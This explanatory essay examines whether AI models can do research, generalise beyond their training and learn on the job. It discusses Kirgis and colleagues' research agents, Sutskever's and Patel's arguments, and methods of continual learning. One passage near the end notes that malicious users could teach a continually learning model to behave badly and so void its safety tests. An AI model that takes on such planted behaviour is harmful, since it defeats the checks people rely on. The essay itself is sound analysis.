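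The agents did all the engineering except for one bug in the harness, which the researchers had to patch. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so a lack of initial ideas was not the reason. But the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on the detector ruled out six approaches in fourteen hours and, with 110 hours left, decided to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". David Africa found the other paper's experimental choices "bizarre". Both also said the writing was hard to follow.

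The agents' AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The study had five runs: two pilots, the two main runs, and a repeat of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, already had their own answers to the questions, and were coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. Still, inferring that a task is impossible because six approaches failed is plainly a reasoning error, regardless of who grades the paper.

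In these failures, the agents had reasonable ideas but judged them badly, which doesn't fit the idea that models lack only new concepts. A good idea that is poorly tested in an experiment can look exactly like a bad one, whereas a false step in mathematics eventually produces a contradiction or a gap that someone can point to.

### Is discovery more than recombination?

Most human mathematics would count as recombination too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing ideas, even when the arrangement is new. The people who used Golod–Shafarevich sequences to build codes were doing much the same thing as OpenAI's model, so it would be unfair to dismiss the unit distance disproof because its parts were old. Gowers expects any remaining human advantage to be that people find some proofs more efficiently, not that they can think in ways models cannot.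 If he is right, what models can prove by recombining ideas is limited by how long a chain of unobvious steps they can find, and that length has been growing quickly.

Others think the harder part of research comes before the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, writes that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Lemmas are the intermediate results that a long proof needs. Litt's point is a good objection to treating Bloom's list as a measure of research ability, but it doesn't clearly separate what people do from what models do. People chose the unit distance problem, but the model had to find its own lemmas.

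That choice can matter a lot. In thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved one of the August results once people asked them to. If so, those models already had the ability, but nobody had asked them to use it. Knowing that a problem is within reach is also a valuable hint in Gowers's sense. Terence Tao, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what goals to pursue. None of the tests above scores a model on the questions it asks, so whether models are bad at choosing questions is still mostly a matter of opinion.

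There is better evidence that results in checkable fields make models look more capable than they are. Developers can train a model on any number of problems whose solutions a program can score, and Kirgis's agents did badly where no such program existed. But the contrast with OpenAI's results is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI published the successes of its strongest models, while Kirgis and colleagues reported every run of older ones. The unit distance disproof was also in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Lean versions came later, so any help the model got from automatic checking probably came during training.

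Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models. Including Astra would make the comparison much fairer. If Astra also abandoned good hypotheses after weak tests, its success in mathematics would be weak evidence about research in fields without a checker. If the original authors accepted its papers, the 2026 failures would look more like weaknesses of particular models.

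## Sutskever's claim that models generalise worse than people

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments, yet one concluded a task was impossible because six approaches had failed. Ilya Sutskever thinks models combine impressive performance with such elementary failures mostly because they generalise poorly. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he gave an example from programming. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second bug. When the user complains, the model apologises, fixes the second bug and brings back the first.

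Sutskever offered two explanations for how a model that does so well on hard tests can do this. The one he called more whimsical is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded to notice basic things. He also suspects that the people who choose the training tasks take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests on which their company will later report scores. The models get better at the tests, but because they generalise poorly, they improve much less at real work.

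This second explanation requires both poor generalisation and training aimed at the tests. If models generalised well, practice aimed at a programming test would make them better programmers. If companies ignored the tests when choosing training tasks, poor generalisation would lower the test scores as well, and the gap would be smaller. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how badly models generalise, since a company could widen it just by training harder for the tests.

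### The two students

Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

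Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one at university. The comparison illustrates his claim but is weak evidence for it, because it assumes a general talent without explaining it. The student might instead have spent her childhood writing games.

The analogy with two students also conflates two claims. The second student needed less practice, and her ability was more useful outside competitions. The corresponding claims about models are that they need far more data than people to learn something, and that what they learn transfers less to other things.

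Either can be true without the other. Suppose Carla needs 1,000 hours of driving lessons to pass her test, but can then drive a van, tow a trailer and cope with foreign roads. Dan passes after ten hours, but can drive only his instructor's car around his home town. Carla learns slowly but transfers well, while Dan learns quickly but transfers poorly. If Dan needs another ten hours for every new kind of driving and Carla needs none, she will have spent less time than him once there are more than 100 kinds to learn. A model with both weaknesses would need 1,000 hours for each kind of driving.

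Value functions, one of the remedies Sutskever discussed, mainly address the first weakness. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until a program scores the result. A value function estimates the model's progress along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks people have a very reliable value function, partly shaped by emotion, and that it lets learner drivers correct themselves without a teacher. But he also said that the same things can be done without a value function, only more slowly, and he considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem.

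### How much data models and people need

OpenAI Five practised Dota for thousands of times as long as a professional player does. But it learned only that game, so language models are more relevant to this argument.

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Even allowing for tokens being a little shorter than words, the model received roughly 100,000 times as much language. The paper describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give about five. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that young children receive 100,000 to a million words a month, or at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three.

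The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. Llama 3 learned several languages, a lot of programming and a fair amount of medicine from its text, and no 13-year-old knows all that. Sutskever concedes that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, though he thinks teenagers know what they do know "much more deeply". Children also learn from more than words. A toddler who hears "cup" can usually see one and pick it up.

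A fairer comparison limits the model to about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained only on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more of this data, the models improved acceptably at grammar. On word meaning and knowledge of the world, they gained less from extra data than models trained on synthetic text. A plausible reason is that adults don't describe what a toddler can already see, whereas writers often have to spell it out.

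Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. *Children, but not language models* compares vocabulary with the amount of language received and finds that word learning speeds up in children but not in models, even models trained on speech directed at children. If the comparison is fair, a head start cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not by itself make children learn faster over time. But children's brains are still growing, so some of the acceleration may come from maturation rather than from what they have learned.

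The first claim is therefore well supported for a model's initial training. It is much less well supported for later learning, since GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than the median person. Whether Astra is an efficient learner depends on whether its initial training counts as experience or as the equivalent of evolution.

### What evolution supplied

Sutskever himself raised the objection that people may learn quickly because evolution has already equipped them to do so. He thinks the case for this is strong with vision, hearing and movement. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough for driving, although he had spent most of his life at home and seen little variety. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours relies on that evolved visual system, so the example is weak evidence of how well people learn in general.

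He replied by pointing to skills that our ancestors never needed. People learn mathematics and programming reliably, and neither existed until recently, so evolution cannot have prepared us for them specifically. He concluded that people may "just have better machine learning, period". He first included language too, but then put more weight on mathematics and programming. This is sensible because language is far older, and one aim of the BabyLM Challenge is to find out whether innate biases help children learn it.

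The reply is only partly convincing, because a recent skill can draw on old priors. People invented mathematics and programming languages, and tended to keep the notations that other people could learn. A programmer who thinks of files as objects inside folders relies on very old ideas about objects and containers. Chollet's puzzles also assume core knowledge of number and space. So people's speed at learning to program is some evidence that they have a better general method of learning, but part of that speed may come from working with tools designed for human minds.

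If evolution did explain the whole difference, models would still lack the priors it gave us, but developers might supply these through better initial training. If people instead have a better method of learning, researchers would have to discover it. Sutskever favours this second explanation, though he notes that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make people harder to imitate. He told Patel that he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them, so outsiders cannot judge whether it exists.

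### Whether practice on one task helps with another

The natural way to test the second claim is to train a model by reinforcement learning on some tasks and measure its performance on others. It is better to train copies of the same model in the same way, varying only what they practise, than to compare models that companies have already released. As *Breaking Barriers* (2025) points out, the developers of released models used different algorithms and mixed data from several fields, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement.

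*GlyphBench* (2026) makes such a comparison. Researchers trained a model for 100 updates on 100 games and other small tasks with different rules and rewards. They used the same training recipe on 100 mathematics problems and on 100 programming problems. They then tested the models on 31 types of reasoning problem that were not in the training, with three attempts at each problem. They concluded that the games could produce stronger transfer to reasoning than mathematics or code did "in this setting".

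This is good evidence that practice can help with tasks that look quite different, since mathematics would seem to be the better preparation for reasoning. However, the model that played games may have had the unfair advantage of more varied practice, because a game can generate new situations every time the model plays, while a mathematics problem stays the same. The study also compares kinds of practice with each other, so testing whether models transfer less of what they learn than people do would require giving people the same games and reasoning problems.

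*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much less transfer, using an indirect method. It uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy, which steers a language model by choosing which of the model's internal features to adjust as it writes each token. The researchers trained a policy on one test and applied it to another. The table gives the model's accuracy on the second test without steering, with the policy trained on the first test, and with a policy trained on the second.

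| Practised on | Tested on | No steering | Borrowed policy | Policy trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.3% | 31.0% | 55.7% |
| GSM8K | MMLU | 52.1% | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | MMLU | 52.1% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | XSTest (harmless requests that look harmful) | 85.1% | 86.4% | 87.6% |

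Practice on academic subjects made the model ten points worse at school mathematics, and practice on mathematics barely helped with academic subjects. Some transfer did occur in the last two rows, where the borrowed policy achieved about half the gain of direct practice.

This is weak evidence about models in general, because the language model's weights stayed fixed. A policy that can only adjust existing features has less scope to learn a general skill than a model whose weights change. Each borrowed policy also acted at the layer that suited its original test, which may have been the wrong layer for the new one. The researchers argue, however, that the distance between layers does not explain the pattern.

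Transfer can fail even when the underlying problem is the same. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a model learned to follow chains of symbols by running part of its network repeatedly. It was then tested on the same kind of problem in words, where Ben hands a token to Max, Max hands it to Eve, and so on, and the model has to name the final holder. Training on symbols alone barely helped. After training on words, the model got 82.8% right at ten handoffs but only 32.0% at twelve. A person with a pencil who can follow ten handoffs can follow twelve. The training used worked answers instead of rewards, and the architecture was unusual, so the result illustrates poor transfer more than it tests how current models learn.

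*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives a larger example from software. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-built tasks and tested it before and after on six outside benchmarks, using the same harness each time. All six involve coding or work at a computer terminal, so even a large improvement would be transfer between fairly similar jobs. The researchers compared the model's attempts before and after training, and each change in behaviour they identified was one that the training tasks and reward favoured. That fits Sutskever's account, but such behaviour need not be limited to coding, since a model rewarded for checking its code might also check its arithmetic.

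These studies support a modest version of the second claim, that practice transfers, but unevenly and sometimes very little. Whether models generalise "dramatically worse than people" remains largely untested, because none of the comparisons includes people who had the same practice.

### Training on every kind of task

Poor transfer may not matter much if a developer can train a model on everything it will need to do. In the interview, Patel told Sutskever that a company can either keep adding training environments or look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at others. Sutskever had heard that all the companies had teams building new environments. Chollet criticises tests on the grounds that developers can buy skill, but buying skill may be a good plan for a business.

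The plan could work on the recurring bug that Sutskever described. In 1,000 of the Kimi tasks, the model has to change an existing program. Some hidden tests check that the requested change works, and others check that whatever worked before still does. A model that creates one bug while fixing another will often fail the second group. Enough practice on these tasks could remove the fault without making the model generalise better, and the user would have no reason to care that its generalisation hadn't improved.

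How far the plan can go depends on how work is distributed between common and rare tasks. As an invented example, suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the kth most common makes up a share of all work proportional to 1/k. (Word frequencies in a language roughly follow this pattern, but work may not.) If a company trains a model on the K most common kinds, the share of work it covers is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

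A thousand environments, one for each kind, would cover 52% of the work. Each tenfold increase in environments would add 16 percentage points, so ten thousand would cover 68% and a hundred thousand would cover 84%.

A model trained to do 84% of tasks also can't necessarily replace 84% of workers. If a worker does 20 tasks a day, drawn at random from all the work, the model's training will cover every task on only about 3% of days. On the other days, a person has to handle the exceptions, assuming the model detects them.

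Even limited transfer would change these figures a lot. If practice on one kind of task also prepared the model for nine similar kinds, a thousand environments could at best train it as well as ten thousand would without transfer. The reply to Sutskever is therefore more convincing if it claims only that generalisation may not have to reach the human level, and accepts that improving it somewhat could greatly reduce the number of environments a company needs.

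Without transfer, models trained under the plan should be best at common, stable work that a program can score. They should do much worse on rare tasks, such as the claim for the barn that burned down because of a drone, even when an ordinary employee finds those tasks no harder. When an insurance firm changes its rules, someone also has to notice that the old training no longer fits, build a new environment and retrain the model. In the meantime, the firm can put a written rule into the model's context, so changes that nobody has written down should cause the most trouble.

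Researchers could check this by choosing common and rare tasks that people find equally difficult, and tracking a model's errors on both as its developer adds training environments. If the model improves only on the common tasks, it is mostly acquiring specific skills, but if it also improves on the rare ones, it is generalising. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was a success on an extremely rare task, though in a field where developers can generate plenty of related practice.

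Supporters of the plan also argue that AI research matters more than other kinds of work. A model good enough at it could look for the learning method Sutskever thinks is missing, and nobody would need to finish building environments for everything else. Poor generalisation would then be a temporary obstacle. The argument depends on whether practice can teach the judgement that Kirgis's agents lacked, in a field where a program often can't tell a promising idea from a bad one.

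Sutskever would still say the plan has the wrong goal. He told Patel that by the usual meaning of the term, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to get it. He wants to build something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This goal is closer to ARC Prize's definition of AGI than to the one in OpenAI's Charter.

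### Whether Sutskever has changed his mind

He has softened his prediction about current methods. In the interview, he said they would "go some distance and then peter out", though he expected companies to earn enormous revenue from them. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports a clarification he posted on X within days. He wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing.

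In July 2026, Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia that will increase its computing power about tenfold. In the announcement from NVIDIA (2026), he said the company now has "research that is worthy of scaling up". This is largely consistent with what he had told Patel, that the company had enough computing power to test its ideas but that building the very best system would take much more. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he said the research concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", so he was apparently still looking to people for the missing principle.

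Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in late August that SSI's first product might be close. A model that learned new skills from far less data than its rivals would be better evidence for Sutskever's view than anything he has said so far. In November 2025, he forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

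## Patel's claim that models cannot learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, is more concerned with what happens after a developer releases a model. He uses models to help produce his podcast. In a June 2025 essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that their main weakness at work is that they never get better at it.

### Transcripts, essays and saxophones

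Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might do no better in the first week, but Patel could tell an employee what was wrong and expect the next transcript to improve. With a model he could only adjust the prompt, which never produced comparable progress. He still paid a person to do the transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically do them.

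Patel thinks people are useful at work more because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements than because of their raw intelligence. His own editors became very good by noticing what excited him and what worked with the audience, and nobody had to build practice tasks for each part of their job.

Patel's best-known illustration is a saxophone lesson. A student plays for the first time, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student will manage it on the first attempt. He says people who use models are in this teacher's position, because they can only pass on instructions.

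Patel has a different problem when he drafts essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites one and shows the model his version, it gives good suggestions for the next. The model can evidently learn what he wants from a little text, but it doesn't retain this for the following session. Saving the rewritten paragraph might have been enough, because it conveyed what he wanted, whereas the saxophone students fail because notes cannot convey the skill. Much of the disagreement about Patel's essay depends on whether ordinary office work is more like drafting essays or learning the saxophone.

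Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, models could automate white-collar work within five years, because companies could easily collect data on each job. Patel expected models trained on that data to do many subtasks passably but not the whole job.

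### Training office skills in advance

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cited AI companies' spending as evidence that models cannot learn on the job. The companies buy practice environments to teach models office skills, while people don't have to practice using every program they might one day need. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

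Patel's argument assumes that on-the-job learning would make it wasteful to teach models skills before release, that AI companies know roughly how close they are to such learning, and that AGI requires it. The first assumption is the weakest, because teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having the model relearn it at each customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training environment for one skill costs $1 million, and that a model learning the skill on the job wastes $50 in time and mistakes at each new customer. Training before release is then cheaper if more than 20,000 customers need the skill. Far more people than that use Excel, so even a company whose model could learn any skill on the job would teach it Excel before release.

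Patel anticipated this reply and accepted it for browsers and other common tools, but he argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. But someone would have to train it on the way her lab prepares slides, and then train it again for the lab's next small task. On the invented figures, a skill that five people need costs $200,000 a person to teach in advance and $50 to learn at work.

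This is a good argument that on-the-job learning would be valuable, but it does not show that the companies' spending reveals their expectations. The companies seem to pay for skills that many customers need. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions recruiting experts to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of cross-border leveraged buyouts, a narrow task but one that many finance firms do. A developer could sensibly buy this training whether it expected on-the-job learning in two years or in twenty, since it needs revenue in the meantime.

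In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated AI researcher would find the missing learning method. He doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also pointed out that a company trying to automate AI research does not need to teach its model to make a consultant's slides. Within a year he had changed his mind about the automated researcher.

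### Keeping everything in the context

Developers can give a model lasting memory by lengthening its context, saving notes, searching stored documents or changing its weights. The simplest method is to keep everything in the context. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) presents the case for this method fairly, although Patel disagrees with it. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth the salary. If a model's context could hold six months of experience, its weights might never have to change.

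Six months of words would nearly fit already. Patel estimates elsewhere that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Six months is roughly 1,000 working hours, or two million words. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, by January 2026 several companies had models with contexts of one to two million tokens. (Images and video take up much more room, and the model's own reasoning adds to the total.)

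A full context takes a lot of memory. A model stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again for every new word. The cache grows with the context, and each user needs a separate one, so Patel thinks this approach will not scale.

Models also tend to perform worse as their context fills up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that this may happen when a developer trains a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle. Patel took this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not carry over to long ones, though he said he might be reading too much into it. If Amodei is right, training on longer contexts should help, but practice tasks that last for months would be slow and expensive.

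Summarising old material helped GPT-6 Astra within a single game, but it worked less well for Patel in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After a summary, Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had found with the model after a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

### Notes and searches

Notes take little storage, people can read and correct them, and a different model can use them. They were still the usual method in August 2026, when Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described continual learning as "entirely explicit". Software collects huge numbers of text files and tries to put the right ones into the context at the right moment. A note is useless if the model drew the wrong lesson, or if the lesson is hard to put into words.

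When there are too many notes or documents to read each time, the software has to search them and add only the best matches to the context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and chatbots also use it when they search the web. It keeps the context short, but the search can return the wrong material. Pathways AI criticizes Claude's memory system because it might end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

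A search that misses a relevant note is harder to notice than one that returns an irrelevant note. Suppose a model handles a claim for storm damage and records that the manager makes exceptions for customers who have been with the firm for twenty years. The next such customer claims for a burst pipe. A search for similar claims may not find the note, while Ben would remember it as soon as he saw how long the customer had been with the firm.

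*Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models get better at expert-level exam questions when they can save lessons from earlier ones. The table gives average accuracy in six subjects.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 46.8% | 51.4% |
| Saves lessons from its own attempts (ReasoningBank) | 45.7% | 48.3% |
| Saves lessons from its own attempts (Memp) | 46.5% | 49.9% |
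| Trained to search the web afresh for each question | 54.0% | 57.7% |
| Trained to search the web and save general procedures (Search2Skill) | 55.0% | 60.7% |

The models did slightly worse when given notes on their own attempts. Ye and colleagues argue that a model cannot extract knowledge from its attempts if it never had that knowledge. Their system searches the web for the missing knowledge and writes it up as a reusable procedure, which raised accuracy by eight or nine points. But a model trained only to search got most of this improvement, so saving and reusing procedures together account for at most one to three points.

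How notes are written also matters, since saving general procedures worked 4.5 points better than saving the raw search results. Memp's lessons did improve results by about two points on a separate test with held-out questions. Exam questions may understate the value of memory, since jobs are more repetitive than exams. But in *Continual-ARC*, where the rules repeated, a small model's own notes also produced no measurable saving.

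### Changing the weights

Training can store a lesson in a model's weights, where it takes up no context and doesn't have to be retrieved. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. The network multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. It has learned to answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1), using a = 1 and b = 1. Now a user wants the answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Only a affects that answer, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1. The network now answers (1, 0) correctly, but it answers 4 for (1, 1). Training on both examples together would find a = 3 and b = −1, which gets both right, but training on the new example alone doesn't change b.

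Each of a language model's weights can contribute to many abilities, so forgetting can affect almost any of them. Transformer reports that researchers first observed the problem in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that larger language models may forget more. People forget more gradually. The brain's hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly.

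Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, though this makes every update more expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, which take up about as much storage as a short phone video. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. LoRA works for small adjustments, but according to Transformer it cannot handle larger changes in skill.

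Researchers are also trying new designs. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, did better than standard models on several benchmarks. But it has at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and Google did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

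Rich Sutton is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital reports that he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. His company has yet to show this in a model that does office work.

Even without forgetting, giving each person their own weights would be expensive. A chip can normally load one set of weights and use it to answer thousands of people at once. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time. A person with a private copy of the weights might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. A large company could share one copy among its staff, and small LoRA adapters would avoid much of the problem.

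Companies also have reasons to keep the weights frozen. If every conversation changed the model, malicious users could teach it to behave badly, and the safety tests run before its release might no longer apply. So the lack of models that learn from their conversations doesn't prove that nobody can build one. Still, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, and by late November Patel had no model that could replace his video editor.

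### Better notes or better learning

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Patel's trouble with essays "totally a Skill Issue". He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model Patel's style, Patel can collect good examples and start every session with them. If Claude Code forgets the reason for an optimisation, a comment in the code can explain it, as it would for a human programmer. For deeper preferences, Mowshowitz suggested that Patel could use LoRA or retrain the model from time to time.

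Mowshowitz also doubts the saxophone analogy. He argues that a teacher of models can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary, with notes as long as several novels. The student can also build tools. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. That would produce the music without teaching the student to play.

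Mowshowitz adds that Patel's hundred hours are very little compared with what it takes to train a person. Many employees cost more than they bring in for years, and a doctor needs most of a decade of training after college. The comparison is fair about the time and money involved, but it ignores who does the work of training. Patel's editors noticed most of their own mistakes, while Mowshowitz's solutions usually need someone to choose the examples, write the comment and decide when to retrain. A model that reliably did these things itself would be learning on the job for most practical purposes, even with frozen weights.

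The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to Patel's June essay, thinks models and people differ in degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet turned it into a convenient product.

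Nathan Lambert, whom Transformer quotes, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers find irresistible but may not need to solve. He expects that making systems larger will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

Patel's experience may also be unusual. Matt Reardon, in a reply Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Patel of assuming that the work he knows best is harder than average to automate. Mowshowitz agrees that a successful podcaster's work is unusually individual, and says most hours of white-collar work are not. Patel thinks every job involves a hundred small tasks a day that depend on judgement and local knowledge, but neither side offers measurements.

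An employer could test how much continual learning a job needs by giving capable newcomers all the firm's documents and comparing their work with that of experienced staff. If the newcomers did nearly as well within days, the job would need little continual learning, and a model that could read and use the same documents would have a good chance of doing it.

### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that current methods are missing something. He expects a major change to the algorithms behind language models, and Transformer reports that he thinks continual learning is only "three or four or five" big papers away. Patel titled their October 2025 interview "AGI is still a decade away", and in its subtitle Karpathy calls the remaining problems tractable but difficult.

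Patel and Karpathy differ on how closely AI should follow human learning. In the interview, Patel argued that evolution gave people a way of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, and concluded that models lack lifetime learning. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy agreed that our DNA includes learning algorithms, but said that developers are trying to make useful things rather than animals. He called the models they know how to build "ghosts", meaning that they imitate what people have written. Patel sees a model's inability to learn as an employee does as a reason to doubt that it can do an employee's job, but on Karpathy's view, a ghost might do much of the job in another way.

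### Why OpenAI's agents need help

OpenAI published some data from its own research in September 2026, when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes how sceptics use OpenAI's data to argue that AI can automate only short pieces of research.

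The figure fits Patel's account, but it does not show that poor learning was the cause. A person may step in because the instructions were unclear, the agent lacked permission or it made an ordinary mistake in reasoning. An agent that remembered every earlier project could still have all of these problems. In June 2025, Greenblatt thought that software agents fell short of people mainly because they were confused or bad at managing a task, and that most useful work had some bottleneck other than learning on the job.

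The figure also covers only successful tasks, some of which may have succeeded because a person intervened, though new human researchers also ask for help during a day's work. A record of the corrections would be more informative. If staff kept correcting the same mistake for months, the agents were probably failing to learn from feedback, but if the mistakes were new each time, that would suggest weak judgement or poor generalisation. OpenAI could also give half of its agents the corrections from earlier projects and see whether they needed less help than the rest.

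### Patel's change of mind

Patel maintained his complaint during 2026. In June he added that reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical conditions, which is impossible when the task is running an election campaign or building a business. In August he repeated that a model writing files to itself between sessions could not do a whole job as well as a person.

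In November, Patel dropped his conclusion that AGI must be far off because models cannot learn on the job. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that automated AI research will bring superintelligence by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that weak learning still makes models less productive, and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he now believes a system with this weakness can do AI research well enough to produce successors that don't have it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had made much the same argument in reply to Patel's June 2025 essay.

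Patel's new reason is that AI research, like mathematics, has results that a program can score. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how many open problems it solves or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that better learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it is now the design behind today's language models. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

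The AI researcher Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is choosing a measure that a system can satisfy only if it has the ability one wants. Patel's video game example supports her. He says a key difference between people and current AI is how quickly people learn new games, yet GPT-6 Astra already learns ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than the median person and still cannot do his editor's job. Longer and richer games might be a better measure, but someone would have to show that.

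His older objection also still partly holds, because a long research project depends on remembering which experiments failed and why. Notes may be more useful in research than in a video editor's job, since researchers already write down their methods and results. In June 2025, Patel argued that text summaries would be too brittle for most work, but even then he made an exception for software engineering.

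## Two experiments on keeping and reusing a learned rule

Suppose Ben works out that his insurance firm pays for storm damage to a roof only if someone has inspected the roof in the past five years. He has kept the rule if he can settle another roof claim next month without asking his manager again. He can reuse it in other ways if he can also spot a colleague's mistaken payment or tell a customer what would have made a rejected claim valid. What he learned transfers if it helps him work out a different rule, such as the one for burst pipes.

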